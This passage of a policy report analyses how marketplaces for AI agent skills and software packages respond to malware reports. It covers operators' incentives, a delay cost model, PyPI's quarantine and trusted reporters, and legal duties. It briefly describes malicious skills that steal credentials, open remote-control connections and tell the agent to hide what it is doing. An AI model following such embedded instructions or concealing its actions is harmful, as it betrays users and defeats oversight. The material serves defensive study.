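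The user has the most to lose and often can't tell that anything is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a skill called email that sends the attacker a hidden copy of every message, and one called pptx that tries every 30 seconds to open a connection through which the attacker can control the computer. In 115 of their 157 malicious skills, they found behaviour that nobody could have guessed from the description. Some skills also instruct the agent not to mention what it is doing. Users who notice a loss a month later, such as missing cryptocurrency, have little reason to connect it to a skill that makes slides.

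Buyers cheated by fake escrow agents knew which website had taken their money, but users harmed by the money-radar skill's commission links may never realise it. The operator can't expect notices from users about skills like that, so a low number of complaints is very weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### Security vendors as reporters

Most reports that don't come from users or brand owners come from security companies and academics. What the companies earn from a discovery affects what they look for and when they publish it.

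In the week of the Black Hat conference in August, Zenity revealed the skills campaign, launched a free service called AI Total that runs skills in a sandbox, and announced $125 million in new investment (Zenity, 2026). Its summary of the week ends by inviting readers to sign up for a product demonstration. In its report on the campaign, The Next Web accepted Zenity's findings but pointed out the company's commercial interest. In June, the company AIR had received press coverage for its harmless fake skill, including Constantin's report.

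The discoveries are still real, and publicity can improve a marketplace for everyone. According to Unit 42, early reports from security companies led ClawHub to start working with VirusTotal. A bank's take-down contractor would have had no reason to press for that, because it is paid to remove sites that imitate its client.

Publicity's weakness is that it favours popular skills. This bias isn't entirely bad, since install counts are somewhat related to harm, but obscure skills can go unreported for a long time, much like the credential stealer on PyPI.

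Publicity could also tempt a company to delay reporting an add-on. A finding draws more attention if it is new on the day of a conference talk, and the install count makes a better headline after it has grown for three weeks. Zenity Labs' own timeline shows no such delay in the skills campaign. Its researchers found the skills late on 1 August, Vercel and GitHub heard almost immediately, and the skills were gone on 2 August. Zenity announced its findings publicly on 6 August. Preparing for Black Hat may even have shortened the exposure, since the researchers found the skills while running a large batch of tests for the conference.

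Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills in public marketplaces, but its summary doesn't include the dates it found or reported them. Companies rarely publish both dates, and an outsider would need both to show that a company had delayed a notice. No documented case shows a company delaying a notice about a malicious skill for a conference, but the available evidence would be unlikely to reveal one.

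Researchers sometimes publish their findings before all the malicious add-ons have been removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes 76 ClawHub skills that its researchers manually confirmed were malicious. They left some out of the published list, partly because those skills were still active, and they hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged. Leaving out a live skill avoids advertising it to other criminals, but it also prevents users from checking whether they have it and other marketplaces from searching for copies.

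Academics have a different reason to press for removals, because they can present them as confirmation that their verdicts were right, as Liu and colleagues did. They have much less reason to follow up once the paper appears. They also tend to report skills in one large batch. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces and flagged 620, of which two of its authors confirmed 400. They had reported all 400 and were still waiting for the operators to confirm them when they wrote the paper.

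A batch of 400 skills is a lot for a small team of moderators to review, and the first skill a researcher confirms may go unreported for weeks until the last is confirmed. Researchers would lose almost nothing by sending each notice on the day of confirmation, because an operator can remove a skill without publishing the finding. Security companies would also lose almost nothing by telling the operator early. They wouldn't have to give their data to a competitor, which was Olson's worry in 2008, and they could still announce the discovery at a conference.

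## What operators gain and lose by removing add-ons quickly

Once a good notice arrives, the add-on stays up until the operator acts. Acting within an hour means paying someone to be on duty, and an operator may decide that the extra speed isn't worth the money. That decision depends partly on who is harmed by the delay.

### Who pays for speed and who pays for delay

| Source | Cost | Who bears most of it |
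|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reviewers' pay | Operator |
| Speed | Honest add-ons removed by mistake | Their publishers and users, though the operator gets the complaints |
| Speed | Lost fees or commissions | Operator |
| Speed | A smaller catalogue | Operator |
| Delay | Stolen passwords and money | Users and their employers |
| Delay | Lost trust and bad press | Operator, if people blame the marketplace |
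| Delay | Fines and lawsuits | Operator, if a regulator or a victim takes action |

The operator pays for most of what makes removal faster, but delay harms it only indirectly. Victims who never trace a theft to a skill can't blame the marketplace.

Operators can also leave the checking to their users. Anthropic's malware scan covers only Enterprise customers, and Novaknown reports that the company tells everyone else to read the code themselves. This is unfair to small customers and inefficient, because many small teams must each read the same code that Anthropic could scan once for everyone.

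### A model of the operator's choice

Suppose that removing a malicious skill after a notice takes $T = k/e$ hours, where $e$ is the operator's effort. One unit of effort gets the skill removed in $k$ hours, and two units get it removed in half the time. Each unit costs $c$. Until the removal, installs arrive at a rate of $r$ per hour and each does $h$ dollars of harm (the $L$ of the earlier harm formula). The operator bears a share $s$ of this harm and users bear the rest. The operator's total cost is

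$$C = ce + srhT = ce + \frac{srhk}{e}.$$

More effort raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where $c = srhk/e^2$, which gives a delay of

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{kc}{srh}}.$$

An operator that bears 1% of the harm therefore chooses a delay ten times as long as one that bears all of it, since the square root of 100 is 10.

With $k = 100$, $c = \$100$, $r = 50$ and $h = \$20$, an operator that bears all the harm removes the skill in about 3 hours, spending $3,160 on effort while the skill does $3,160 of harm. An operator that bears 1% of the harm takes about 32 hours and spends only $316, but the skill does $31,600 of harm. The slower operator saves about $2,850 by letting the harm grow by about $28,500, and users bear 99% of the increase.

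The square root also means that raising $s$ from 1% to 4%, whether through legal liability or bad press, only halves the delay. Halving the cost of effort shortens the delay by 29%. A skill with a hundred times as many installs gets removed ten times as fast, so even a fairly indifferent operator will act quickly when a skill is popular enough.

### What the model leaves out

The model starts with a notice, so it doesn't cover the time before anyone reports the skill. It also assumes that the operator earns nothing from the malicious listing. If the listing brings in $g$ dollars an hour, the delay becomes

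$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{kc}{srh - g}}.$$

In the example, the operator with a 1% share loses $10 for each hour of delay. If it also earns $7.50 an hour from the listing, the delay doubles to 63 hours. If it earns $10 or more an hour, it has no financial reason to remove the listing. Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh are free to install, so $g$, the operator's hourly earnings from a listing, is probably close to zero on those platforms.

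The most important omission is the cost of removing honest add-ons by mistake. Suppose the operator thinks a reported skill is malicious with probability $p$, and finding out for certain would take $t$ hours. Delisting it immediately saves the operator $srht$ if the skill is malicious and costs it $D$ if the skill is honest. Immediate delisting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{D}{D + srht}.$$

With a ten-hour check and a $D$ of $100, an operator that bears all the harm should delist once the probability that the add-on is malicious reaches 1%, while one that bears 1% of the harm should wait until it reaches 50%. An operator can therefore really be worried about mistakes and still be slow mainly because other people bear most of the harm from the delay.

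The 1% threshold would be terrible for honest publishers, because nearly all the publishers delisted at that probability would be honest. The threshold is so low because $D$ includes only the operator's own loss. If each mistaken removal costs $10,000 once the publisher's loss is included, the threshold for an operator that bears all the harm goes back up to 50%. A marketplace could therefore remove add-ons too readily if it ignored its publishers' losses, although ignoring its users' losses makes it remove them too slowly.

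### Meta's limits on scam enforcement

The most detailed internal evidence about revenue comes from advertising, where the operator earns money from every scam ad. In late 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents it had obtained from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (articles republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud and expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

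In the first half of 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion in six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, so the team could have blocked ads worth about 4% of that amount before reaching the limit. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Fortune (2025) reports that when staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object.

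Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. That threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one, because an advertiser at the threshold is 19 times as likely to be fraudulent as honest. Below the threshold, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads. Lawfare argues that the higher prices were as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter scammers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that scam reports had fallen in tests and that ad revenue had dipped slightly, which is some evidence against Lawfare's argument.

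Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. Fear of mistakes could explain a high threshold, but it can't easily explain why the threshold was so much higher for big spenders. Wrongly banning one does cost Meta more, but after 500 flags there can't be much honest doubt that the advertiser is committing fraud.

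The clearest evidence that revenue mattered comes from Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta had the staff and a method that worked, so a lack of staff or knowledge doesn't explain the reversal. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

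Meta also disputes Reuters' overall account. Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Even if Reuters is right, a skill marketplace with no advertising or commissions doesn't have Meta's main reason for delay.

### Apple's reviewers

Apple's App Store is a closer comparison than advertising because it distributes software and Apple takes a commission on many sales. Epic Games sued Apple over the store's rules, and the 2021 trial made some of Apple's internal evidence public. Apple had about 500 human reviewers. The judge found that it had been slow to hire more or to adopt automated tools, even though the store's profit margins were "extraordinarily high".

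Apple could have afforded more reviewers. The judge reasoned that a rival store could have pushed Apple to improve the App Store, but Apple didn't allow one on the iPhone. In the model, $s$ is lower when users can't switch to another store, because the operator loses less of their business when it serves them badly.

The best-known criticism came from Eric Friedman, who led Apple's fraud engineering unit and compared the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight", according to 9to5Mac. Epic chose that quotation to help win its case, and the judge's conclusion was milder. She found that human reviewers stopped some malware that posed as ordinary apps, and that the error rate was fairly small, at around 15% in 2015. Apple also advertises the iPhone's security, so it has something to lose when malware gets through. All of this concerns checks before publication, and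 Apple may handle notices differently.

### Operators that earn little from listings

PyPI shows that a platform with a small safety staff can respond quickly to malware reports. It earns nothing from listing packages and relies on sponsors. Its only full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*). Yet PyPI (2025) says it handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours.

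PyPI's light workload makes quick removal easier, though. It processed a little over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or about six a day. By comparison, Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. PyPI's outside reporters probably also do much of the investigation before an administrator sees the case, which lowers $k$ in the model. People who volunteer for a registry may also care about its users, which affects their decisions in the same way as a higher $s$, even if the harm never costs them any money.

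Google's incentives in the Chrome Web Store are harder to explain. In Strike Graph's 2024 podcast *Security threats from the Chrome Web Store with Sheryl Hsu*, Hsu doubted that Google makes money from having more extensions and pointed out that thorough tests take time and computing power. The host, Justin Beals, argued that nobody has enough staff to check some 150,000 extensions after every revision.

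Beals is probably right about full manual checks, but searching for copies of extensions that Google has already removed would take far fewer people. Hsu thought that finding duplicates shouldn't be hard for Google. Yet Google took almost two months to remove three of the nine screenshot extensions that shared the same code. The delay looks more like low priority than lack of capacity, although Hsu was guessing about Google's methods from outside the company.

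An operator may care about the size of its catalogue even if it earns no commissions. Google spent years postponing the end of its old extension rules, which let extensions run code from outside the store. Beals imagined a meeting at which someone objects that Google would lose 90% of its extensions if it enforced the new rules. An operator has to choose between enforcing a safety rule and keeping its catalogue large whenever the rule would remove many neglected but harmless add-ons.

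### OpenClaw and the effect of publicity

In January 2026, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw's users through its skill marketplace, 404 Media reported. Around the same time, the ClawHavoc attackers began uploading their skills. OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, several times by email, Bluesky and Twitter before he answered one of the tweets. OpenSourceMalware concluded that the team apparently wasn't going to remove the skills. This was too pessimistic, as the manual cleanup had been announced by 3 February.

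ClawHub introduced new rules within days. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) reports that an account had to be a week old before it could publish a skill. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), Steinberger announced the VirusTotal scans together with O'Reilly, who had publicly criticised the marketplace's security weeks earlier.

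The Decoder describes the scanning partnership as a response to the attack. The attack and the press coverage came within the same few days, so it's impossible to say which mattered more. Steinberger may also have needed the researchers' lists before he could do much. A cleanup within four days and new rules within two weeks is a respectable response for a young open-source project hit by hundreds of malicious uploads.

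The effect of publicity is easier to separate from the effect of information in Reuters' reporting on Meta. A Meta employee had been circulating a weekly internal report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them. Meta's staff already knew about both accounts, so Reuters' questions mainly added the prospect of embarrassment.

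Publicity works best against the specific add-ons that a journalist or researcher names. ClawHub flagged the fake Google skill after public warnings, but Snyk reports that clones often appeared within hours. Bad press also did no visible damage to ClawHub's growth. By Koi's counts, its number of skills nearly quadrupled in the first half of February, though it might have grown even faster without the scandal, and a count of skills doesn't measure users' trust.

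OpenClaw kept adding checks after the first wave of coverage. In June, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026), it introduced a card for each skill that describes what the skill does and where it came from. ClawHub verifies this information instead of trusting the publisher's description. OpenClaw's *Security* states that the project doesn't disclose flaws in ClawHub itself by default, but does so when they have a real effect on users, for example when a platform failure lets malicious content reach them. If OpenClaw follows this policy, it will sometimes have to disclose failures that bring it bad press.

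### Vercel, GitHub and the cost of a mistake

Vercel and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the fake Paperclip and Browser Use skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Both had their own reasons to hurry, because the malware searched for GitHub logins, keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud and the settings files of Vercel projects. This threat to customers of the companies' main businesses raises $s$ in the model.

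The skills were also popular. On 11 July, six of them showed a combined 46,600 installs on the 24-hour trending list, or about 1,900 an hour. At that rate, and with the invented numbers from earlier for everything else, even an operator that bears 1% of the harm would remove the skills in about five hours. Both companies deserve credit for responding quickly, but we can't infer from this how they would treat an obscure skill.

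Vercel can fairly say that it acted as soon as it knew about the malicious skills, but it could have known earlier, because its own trending list was promoting them. Examining the ten fastest-growing skills every day would cost much less than reviewing the whole index, and would cover the skills that can do the most harm per hour. The skills stayed up before the notice because Vercel didn't know about them, but looking for malware also costs money, and an operator that bears little of the harm has little reason to pay for it.

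Operators' strongest defence for delay is the fear of making mistakes, because a removal can hurt innocent people even when the malware is unmistakable. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* describes a worm that infected GitHub repositories by adding a 4.3-megabyte file that no legitimate project contains. Most infected repositories were still live when SafeDep checked them, including a Nigerian bank's website and a university course's student work. Nearly all the cleaned repositories belonged to owners with a security team. Deleting the rest would also have taken down the owners' own work, as with the repositories hijacked in the TrojanPony campaign.

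A fake skill from a new account has no honest owner to protect, so protecting owners is a much weaker reason to delay its removal. The main risk is misjudging the skill. That risk is serious when the only evidence is a scanner's alert, since most alerts are wrong, but much smaller when a researcher has already shown which file steals the passwords and where it sends them. If the skill is still up days after the operator received that evidence, a lack of staff or motivation is a more likely explanation than fear of a mistake.

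## Reporting channels, trusted reporters and automatic quarantine

An operator can speed up removal without hiring anyone if good reports reach the right person sooner and wrong decisions are easy to undo. PyPI has worked on both since 2023 and has published unusually detailed figures about that work.

### From email to a shared inbox

Until September 2023, people who found malware on PyPI emailed a security address that forwarded the message to all four administrators. One of them would inspect the package, usually delete it, and reply to the reporter, copying the group. Sometimes two administrators answered the same report, or none did.

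PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* measures response times under the old system using 1,303 email threads from March to mid-August 2023. It defines response time as the time between the first and last messages in a thread, and finds that most responses took less than about eight hours. The analysis excludes seven responses that took more than two weeks. Excluding them is reasonable for describing typical response times, but they were probably the reports that got lost, the failure a new system most needed to fix.

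PyPI then adopted Help Scout, a shared inbox in which administrators can assign, tag and close reports. Administrators answered 80% of the first 31 conversations within an hour, compared with 68% of 59 conversations in the last two weeks of the old data. The share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%, while the share that took more than 12 hours fell from 10% to zero. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the tool kept reports from getting lost but didn't make administrators read them faster.

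The improvement within the first hour could easily be chance with so few conversations. The absence of slow replies is somewhat better evidence. If 10% of replies still took more than 12 hours, the chance of seeing none among 31 would be about 4%.

### Structured reports

In February 2024, PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to every project's page. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, only logged-in users see the button, which helps administrators track reports and prevent abuse. Reporters must give a reason and link to the file or lines that contain the evidence. PyPI also opened a programming interface to selected researchers so that their tools could file reports directly.

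PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year from August 2023, counts 498 reports through the button and 403 through the interface since March 2024, when PyPI began keeping reports after deleting a project. There were 76 reporters, three of whom had sent more than 200 reports each. If these counts all cover the same reports, those three supplied about two thirds of the total. A trusted-reporter scheme can therefore work with very few members, but it would suffer badly if one or two of them lost interest.

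According to the same review, PyPI administrators resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours, and more than 95% of those took less than a minute to handle. The handling time may not include all of the investigation, but most of the response time must have been spent waiting for an administrator to look at the report. PyPI had no round-the-clock team, and one report over the Fourth of July weekend waited more than four days (6,000 minutes).

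PyPI also charted how long malware stayed available during 2024 and found that the time fell from months and days to hours and minutes. The chart leaves out reports from nights and weekends, when waits were longest.

### How quarantine makes mistakes cheaper

Until August 2024, the administrators' main tool was deletion, which they could rarely reverse. An administrator who was unsure about a report had to risk either deleting a legitimate project or leaving malware up.

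PyPI's *Project Quarantine* describes a way to hide a project from the index that installation tools read and stop the owner from changing it, while keeping its files and history. An administrator can later restore or delete the project. The controls are simple enough to use on a phone because administrators often handle reports at night or on holiday.

The earlier model of an operator's choice shows why this allows faster action. Delisting before the check is finished was worthwhile when $p$ exceeded $D/(D + srht)$, where $D$ is the operator's cost of a mistaken removal, $srh$ its hourly loss from delay and $t$ the length of the check. A mistaken deletion has a large fixed cost. A mistaken quarantine costs some amount $q$ for each hour it lasts, so $D = qt$ and the condition becomes

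$$p > \frac{qt}{qt + srht} = \frac{q}{q + srh}.$$

In the earlier example, the operator that bore 1% of the harm lost $10 an hour and should have waited until it was 50% sure. If a mistaken quarantine costs it $1 an hour, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

The length of the check cancels out of the formula, but an honest publisher loses more with every hour of quarantine. If nobody reviews the project for a month, the quarantine is about as bad for the publisher as a removal.

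In the first months, PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project had broken PyPI's rules by disguising its code, and its owner fixed the problem after the administrators contacted them. This low error rate suggests that the administrators could have acted on weaker evidence. An operator that used a 9% threshold would have to restore far more than one project in 140.

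PyPI's quarantine covers a whole project, including older versions. This doesn't matter for a package that was malicious from the start, but for a hijacked package it also blocks the safe versions that people rely on. PyPI considered quarantining single releases but postponed the idea because such cases were rare.

### Trusted reporters and automatic quarantine

Quarantine made it reasonable to act on reports before an administrator had read them. PyPI's 2024 proposal would have quarantined a project after two reports from trusted reporters, or after one trusted report and one ordinary one. Ordinary reports alone could not have triggered a quarantine, however many there were.

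Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety engineer, told Talk Python To Me (2026) that PyPI automatically quarantines a project when certain reporters flag it, because their false-positive rate is so close to zero. A person then reviews the project and either restores or deletes it. Fiedler's main example was Kamil Mańkowski, the volunteer who reported the fake Paperclip and Browser Use packages. Mańkowski's reports often arrive within 30 minutes of a package's publication.

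Automatic quarantine probably wasn't complete at that point. Hopper described it as work in progress in May, and *Alpha-Omega × Python Software Foundation (PyCon US 2026 Sponsor Presentation)* (Larson, 2026) listed it among the next steps in June.

PyPI's published response figures are below.

| Period | How reports arrived | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March–August 2023 | Email | Most within about 8 hours |
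| Last two weeks of those data | Email | 68% within 1 hour |
| From September 2023 | Shared inbox | 80% within 1 hour |
| Year from August 2023 | Shared inbox, then also button and interface | Over 90% within 24 hours |
| 2025, with quarantine available | The same | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |

According to PyPI, the 2025 row covers more than 2,000 reports, the slowest of which took four days. The 24-hour share barely improved on the year from August 2023. PyPI is unlikely to have become slower, even though the table shows a larger share answered within one hour in 2023 than within four hours in 2025. The one-hour figures come from very small samples and measure replies to messages, while the 2025 figures cover a full year of completed cases. But the table doesn't show that a typical report got a faster response. The clearest improvement is among the slowest cases, since some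 responses in 2023 took more than two weeks.

All of these figures measure time from when somebody reports the malware. In July 2025, attackers used a maintainer's stolen login to release malicious versions of num2words, a package that other popular software depends on. Hopper notes that the versions were available for hours before the first report. PyPI's statistics would leave out those hours, however quickly it quarantined the versions after the report.

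### LiteLLM and telnyx

Both parts of the exposure time are known for two attacks in March 2026. One was on LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to language models, and the other was on telnyx, a telecommunications company's Python library. PyPI's *Incident Report* explains that a compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed publishing tokens. The attackers then released versions of both packages that stole passwords and keys.

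| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1h 19m | 1h 45m |
| First report to quarantine | 1h 12m | 1h 57m |
| Total exposure time | 2h 32m | 3h 42m |
| How quarantine began | Administrators, after 13 user reports | Automatically, through trusted reporters |
| Malicious downloads | Over 119,000 | No total stated, perhaps 1,500 |

The malicious LiteLLM versions got about 780 downloads a minute. If that rate was steady, about 62,000 downloads came before the first report and 56,000 after. Quarantining the versions as soon as they were reported would have prevented a little under half of the downloads. Preventing the rest would have required an earlier report or a waiting period before users installed new versions.

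PyPI charted telnyx's downloads but didn't state a total. SecurityWeek says the package normally gets over 670,000 downloads a month, which is about 3,400 in 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs weren't tied to a particular version and so fetched the newest one. If the same share applied to telnyx, there would have been about 1,400 to 1,700 malicious downloads. Some of those did no harm because a typo in the first malicious version stopped its code from running automatically, according to PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026).

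The automatic quarantine was slower than the manual one. If PyPI was using something like its 2024 proposal, the delay could have been the wait for a second trusted report. The security advisory credits two reporters, one from Google and one from the security company Endor Labs, which is consistent with this explanation.

The quarantine also began overnight in New York, where Fiedler works. Telnyx (2026) dates the upload to 03:51 UTC on 27 March, which was 11:51 p.m. on 26 March there, and by PyPI's timing the quarantine began at about 3:33 a.m. If nobody had acted until 9 a.m., the malware would have stayed up for nearly five and a half hours longer. A volunteer administrator elsewhere might have acted before then, so the actual time saved is unknown.

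Telnyx reported in its notice that PyPI had quarantined both versions by 10:13 UTC, 6 hours and 22 minutes after the upload. Both accounts can be correct, since "by" gives only the latest possible time. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI controls the quarantine.

Two cases are too few to measure the effect of automation. LiteLLM gets far more downloads than telnyx, so more people could notice a problem, and the two attacks may have differed in other ways. PyPI could measure the effect much better by comparing its response times to overnight reports from before and after automatic quarantine began. The cases show that the system can quarantine a popular package without waiting for an administrator.

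### ClawHub's report-to-hide rule

ClawHub also hides listings automatically, but its rule from early 2026 gives every user's report the same weight. Any signed-in user can report a skill by giving a reason, and ClawHub hides the skill once more than three users have reported it. Moderators can then restore it, delete it or ban its publisher. Publishing a skill, by contrast, requires a GitHub account at least a week old.

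The rule works without trusted reporters, which suits a new marketplace whose operators haven't had time to judge reporters' records. Its weakness is that four different people have to recognise the same malicious skill. LiteLLM drew 13 reports from 119,000 downloads, or about one for every 9,200. At that rate, a skill would need about 37,000 downloads before its fourth report. The fake clawhub skill had 7,743 downloads when Snyk's researcher found it.

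That comparison probably makes ClawHub look worse than it should, because many package downloads come from automated systems that never report malware. Even if ClawHub users reported ten times as often, a skill would need about 3,700 downloads before the rule hid it. PyPI could act on a single report from someone like Mańkowski, however few downloads the malware has.

According to *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub's reporting channel now covers plugins and packages as well as skills, and accepts reports about suspicious installation instructions and undeclared requests for credentials. This is useful because a user may notice that a skill asks for an unexpected password without being able to prove that it is malware. OpenClaw also lists "quarantined" and "held" among the possible states of a listing, so its moderators have a reversible option like PyPI's.

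### Reporting to the other marketplaces

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry is an index of servers whose code is usually hosted on a package registry such as npm or PyPI. According to the MCP documentation, anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry first, then open a GitHub issue with a title beginning "Abuse report:". This order makes sense because the package registry can stop the downloads. But the process requires two reports, and a server that runs on its publisher's own machines may have no package to report.

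A GitHub issue is public, so other users and marketplaces can see the warning immediately. That might have helped in the cases where nobody passed a warning on. The attacker can also see the issue, and may change the server or delete evidence before anyone investigates.

The Model Context Protocol registry describes its moderation policy as "quite permissive". Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and they do so by hand. The protocol's documentation lists community reporting and stricter limits on submissions only as possible future defences against spam.

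Someone reporting a skill on skills.sh has to contact both Vercel and GitHub. GitHub accepts abuse reports about repositories and malware reports about npm packages through web forms. Neither company appears to publish response times like PyPI's, so it's hard to tell whether a form, an email or a public issue works best.

### False reports

People can also abuse an automatic rule. A competitor might report a harmless skill to get it hidden, or a criminal might try to block a security tool. LiteLLM gets about 1,700 installs a minute on PyPI, so a false quarantine of the whole project would disrupt roughly 100,000 installs an hour.

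ClawHub limits each user to 20 active reports and can ban people who abuse the system. Since hiding a skill takes four reports, $n$ dishonest accounts can hide at most

$$\frac{20n}{4} = 5n$$

skills until moderators start clearing the reports. Four accounts could hide 20 skills. An attacker with 250 accounts could hide 1,250, so the limit helps against a single angry user but much less against an organised campaign. The reasons that reporters must give should help moderators spot such a campaign, but only after the skills have disappeared.

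Under PyPI's 2024 proposal, 250 ordinary accounts could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted report. An attacker would have to take over a trusted reporter's account or earn that status. An attacker could in principle earn it by uploading obvious malware from one account and reporting it from another. PyPI has some protection against this because it admitted reporters to the programming interface individually. It can also withdraw the status after one bad report, which would make the attack harder to repeat.

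Honest mistakes are probably more common than stolen accounts. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. If two trusted reporters each wrongly flagged 1% of them, and their mistakes were independent, each would flag about 1,300 legitimate projects a year, but only about 13 would be flagged by both. Reporters who use the same scanning rules will make many of the same mistakes, so the second report will add little protection. An operator should therefore look for trusted reporters who use different methods.

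### Banning accounts and limiting uploads

A notice about one skill can lead to the removal of hundreds if the operator checks the rest of the publisher's account. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills from 50 accounts. Banning just two of those accounts would have removed 569 of the skills, or 81%. The other 48 accounts had fewer than three malicious skills each on average, so each further ban would have removed far fewer.

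The 81% figure is probably too high for malicious skills in general. The researchers started with skills that had already appeared in public warnings, then searched for others by the same accounts. This method finds all of a prolific attacker's skills but can miss an unknown account with a single skill.

Bans on ClawHub are also largely reversible. According to OpenClaw, lifting a ban restores the publisher's hidden skills but not the upload tokens the ban cancelled. Moderators can also place a temporary hold on an account. ClawHub could reasonably hold every skill from a new account as soon as a trusted reporter shows that one of them is malicious. The same rule would be a mistake for an established publisher, such as LiteLLM's publisher, because its account is more likely to have been stolen.

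An upload limit would take effect before anyone sends a notice. If ClawHub had allowed ten skills per account, the two largest publishers could have uploaded 20 skills instead of 569, and the collection would have contained at most 154. But attackers could still upload 569 skills by opening 57 accounts. In one spam campaign on PyPI, more than 250 accounts published over 1,500 projects, or about six each. A limit of ten might not have stopped any of them.

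The value of both measures depends on how hard it is to get another account. PyPI has blocked registrations from email domains that spammers used, but this also shuts out honest people. It now checks the reputation of individual addresses, and has allowed outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses again. ClawHub's one-week rule makes banned attackers wait, unless they have spare accounts ready. Snyk saw clones of a malicious Google skill appear within hours even after the rule took effect, so some attackers probably had spare accounts.

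### Did the reforms drive attackers away from PyPI?

The security company ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, 43% fewer than the 1,575 in 2024. Over the same period, its count of malicious packages across all open-source platforms rose 73% to more than 10,000, 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*. One possible explanation is that PyPI's faster removals made attacks there less profitable, so attackers gave up or moved to npm.

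Attackers who left PyPI could account for only a small part of npm's increase. The percentages imply about 5,800 malicious packages in total in 2024, of which at most 4,200 were on npm. By 2025, npm had about 9,000. Even if all 684 packages missing from PyPI had moved to npm, they would make up only about 14% of the rise. A single attack, the Shai-Hulud worm, compromised more than 1,000 npm packages.

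The fall on PyPI may not mean much either, because a few large campaigns can dominate a year's count. PyPI's administrators removed about 27,000 projects for malware, spam and similar abuse in 2021 but only about 12,000 in 2022, before any of these reforms. PyPI also made two-factor authentication compulsory for publishers at the start of 2024 and introduced automatic checks for misleading package names in 2025. Either change could have reduced malware independently of the reporting system.

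In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) counts more than 2,800 PyPI malware reports in the year between two PyCon conferences, compared with just over 2,000 in calendar 2025. The periods overlap and one package can draw many reports, so these counts don't prove an increase, but they make a lasting 43% fall harder to believe.

Attackers may instead have changed their methods while staying on PyPI. Larson describes a shift from packages with misleading names to widely used ones. Faster removal could encourage this, because a new package takes time to gain users and a hijacked one already has them. The credential stealer that nobody identified for 44 months had 37,100 downloads, while LiteLLM's malicious versions had three times as many in two and a half hours. But popular packages were always attractive targets, and stolen publishing tokens made them easier to hijack,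 so attackers might have made the same change without PyPI's reforms.

There is also little evidence that attackers left PyPI for agent marketplaces. *MalSkillBench* found nearly the same reverse-shell code, with different server addresses, in a malicious PyPI package and the math-calculator skill. Such code is easy to copy, so this doesn't show that the same person wrote both. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip and Browser Use skills used PyPI and skills.sh in the same month. An attacker who can use several marketplaces at once doesn't need to leave the one that removes malware fastest.

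## Legal duties and liability for slow removal

PyPI shortened its response times without any law requiring it to. Lawmakers who want the same from other operators have to decide what legal effect a notice about a malicious add-on should have. In the United States, a statute usually protects an operator even if it ignores the notice. European Union law and US copyright law protect an operator only until it knows about the illegal material. A few laws also set a deadline for removal.

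| Design | Example | Duty on receiving a notice | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity despite notice | Section 230 (US) | None | Courts dismiss most claims about the listing |
| Liability after notice | Digital Services Act (EU), Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US) | Remove illegal material promptly to keep legal protection | A victim or copyright owner can sue under other laws |
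| Fixed deadline | Network Enforcement Act (Germany, until 2024) | Remove obviously illegal material within 24 hours | A regulator can fine the operator |

An operator that loses its protection under the second design is liable only if some other law, such as negligence law, makes it responsible for the victim's loss.

### Section 230 and a fake wallet app

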